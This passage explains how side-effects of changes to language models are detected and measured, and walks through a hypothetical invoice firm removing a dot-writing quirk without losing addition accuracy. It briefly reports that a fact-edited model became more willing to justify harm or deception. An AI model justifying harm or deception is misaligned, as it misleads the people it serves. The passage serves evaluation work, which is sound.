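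Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compare a model's answers before and after an intervention. They group prompts by topic and give the same prompts to both versions. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference, such as "the second model gives vaguer answers". Another language model then uses this description to score new answers without being told which version wrote them. The researchers keep a description only if the scores separate the two versions better than chance, after allowing for the number of descriptions they tested.

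Each description's AUC measures how well it works. The AUC is the chance that the scores put two answers, one picked at random from each model, in the right order. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

To check the method, Pope and colleagues secretly instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas. The method identified the persona in every run, even though they counted only descriptions from prompts about other traits. They then applied it to three real changes:

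| Change | Personality prompts | Prompts about people and groups | Prompts about misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 of 135 | 25 of 50 | 13 of 15 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 of 135 | 37 of 50 | 13 of 15 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 of 135 | 10 of 50 | 1 of 15 |

The figures are the average number of descriptions that passed the test, rounded to whole numbers.

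Editing facts produced the strangest results. After an edit to a fact about Tirana, the capital of Albania, the model began bringing up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union when asked about other things, and it described entertainers as political figures. A standard yes-or-no personality test had found almost no change.

Unlearning Harry Potter had only mild side effects. The method detected no change in personality, but when asked to complete sentences about real people and groups, the model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong. The best description of these changes had an AUC of only 0.644. This contrasts with the virology losses after RMU, although the two cases differ in the model, the unlearning method and the way researchers looked for damage.

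Testing all 200 groups of prompts costs roughly 18 dollars, at about 9 cents per description. But the method depends on the choice of prompts and can miss rare failures. It also describes differences without explaining them. For example, the edited model became more willing to justify harm or deception, but ten unrelated edits might have had the same effect.

### A procedure for the invoice model

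Suppose the invoice firm has not yet changed its model and wants to get rid of the rows of dots without spoiling the addition.

The firm should start by saving the old weights, together with the software and settings it uses to run them. It can then undo the correction, and it will need the old version for every later comparison. Storage is cheap, since a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. But if the new version also contains improvements that customers want, going back means losing them.

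Next, the firm should look for the cause of the dots by searching its training data for them and checking whether its reward favours them. OpenAI's goblins kept appearing after it retired the personality that had encouraged them, because the cause was still in the training. Knowing the cause may also help show whether the dots are useful. If human raters liked the look of the dots, they may be decoration. If the dots spread while the model was being rewarded only for correct totals, they may be helping it count, though they could also have spread by accident. This search takes staff time, and a firm that bought its model may have no access to the training data.

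Before changing any weights, the firm should consider a filter. The model can keep writing dots and reading them back, while a small program deletes them from the copy the customer sees. The model can then still add, even if its addition depends entirely on the dots. The firm still pays for the model to generate them, and the filter may delete dots that a customer needs, such as those in a table of contents. A filter is also a poor answer to a dangerous quirk, because anyone who gets hold of the weights can run the model without the filter.

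An instruction not to write dots is just as easy to undo but riskier, because it changes what the model writes and so can stop the model from using the dots as a tally. The firm has to test the totals with the instruction in place.

If the firm still wants to retrain the model, it should list the abilities that might use the dots or rely on similar skills, such as adding long numbers, counting items, keeping track of columns and converting currencies. It should score each ability separately, because an average could hide a loss. Writing good tests takes time and the list will never be complete, so it is worth running an automated search as well.

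The firm can reduce the risk by training on the model's own answers. It blocks the dots, asks the old model to add up invoices, and keeps the replies with correct totals. After each round of training, it collects new replies from the latest version. Generating and checking these replies costs the firm more than writing a few hundred tidy examples once, but it should change the model's behaviour less. If the old model almost never gets a total right without dots, the firm will have little to train on and should suspect, before training begins, that the addition depends on the dots.

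The last step is a control edit, a change of equal size aimed at something else. The firm trains a second copy of the old model to use a different greeting, with the same training method and similar replies. Like the cold models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained, this copy shows how much of a loss comes from retraining itself.

To make the two changes equal in size, it is better to train both copies until they have moved about the same distance in KL divergence, each measured on its own training prompts. Matching the change in their weights is less suitable because weight change predicted forgetting poorly in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments.

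Suppose the old model gets 92 per cent of totals right, the corrected one 80 per cent and the control 83 per cent. The correction seems to have cost 12 points, but the control lost 9 without losing its dots. Only

83 − 80 = 3 points

can be put down to removing the dots, and even that is uncertain. If the firm tested each version on a separate set of 1,000 invoices, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points, so a gap of 3 could be chance. Using the same invoices for both versions, or more of them, would make the comparison more precise.

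The control edit requires a second training run for a model that customers won't use. One control may also be unusually harmful or harmless, so a firm with a lot at stake should try several. But the firm can use the result to decide what to do next. If the control lost almost as much ability as the corrected model, the firm should go back to the old weights and train more gently. If the control lost almost nothing, gentler training may not help, and the firm should test whether the old model can add when a program removes its dots. If it can't, the firm should keep the dots and hide them from customers.
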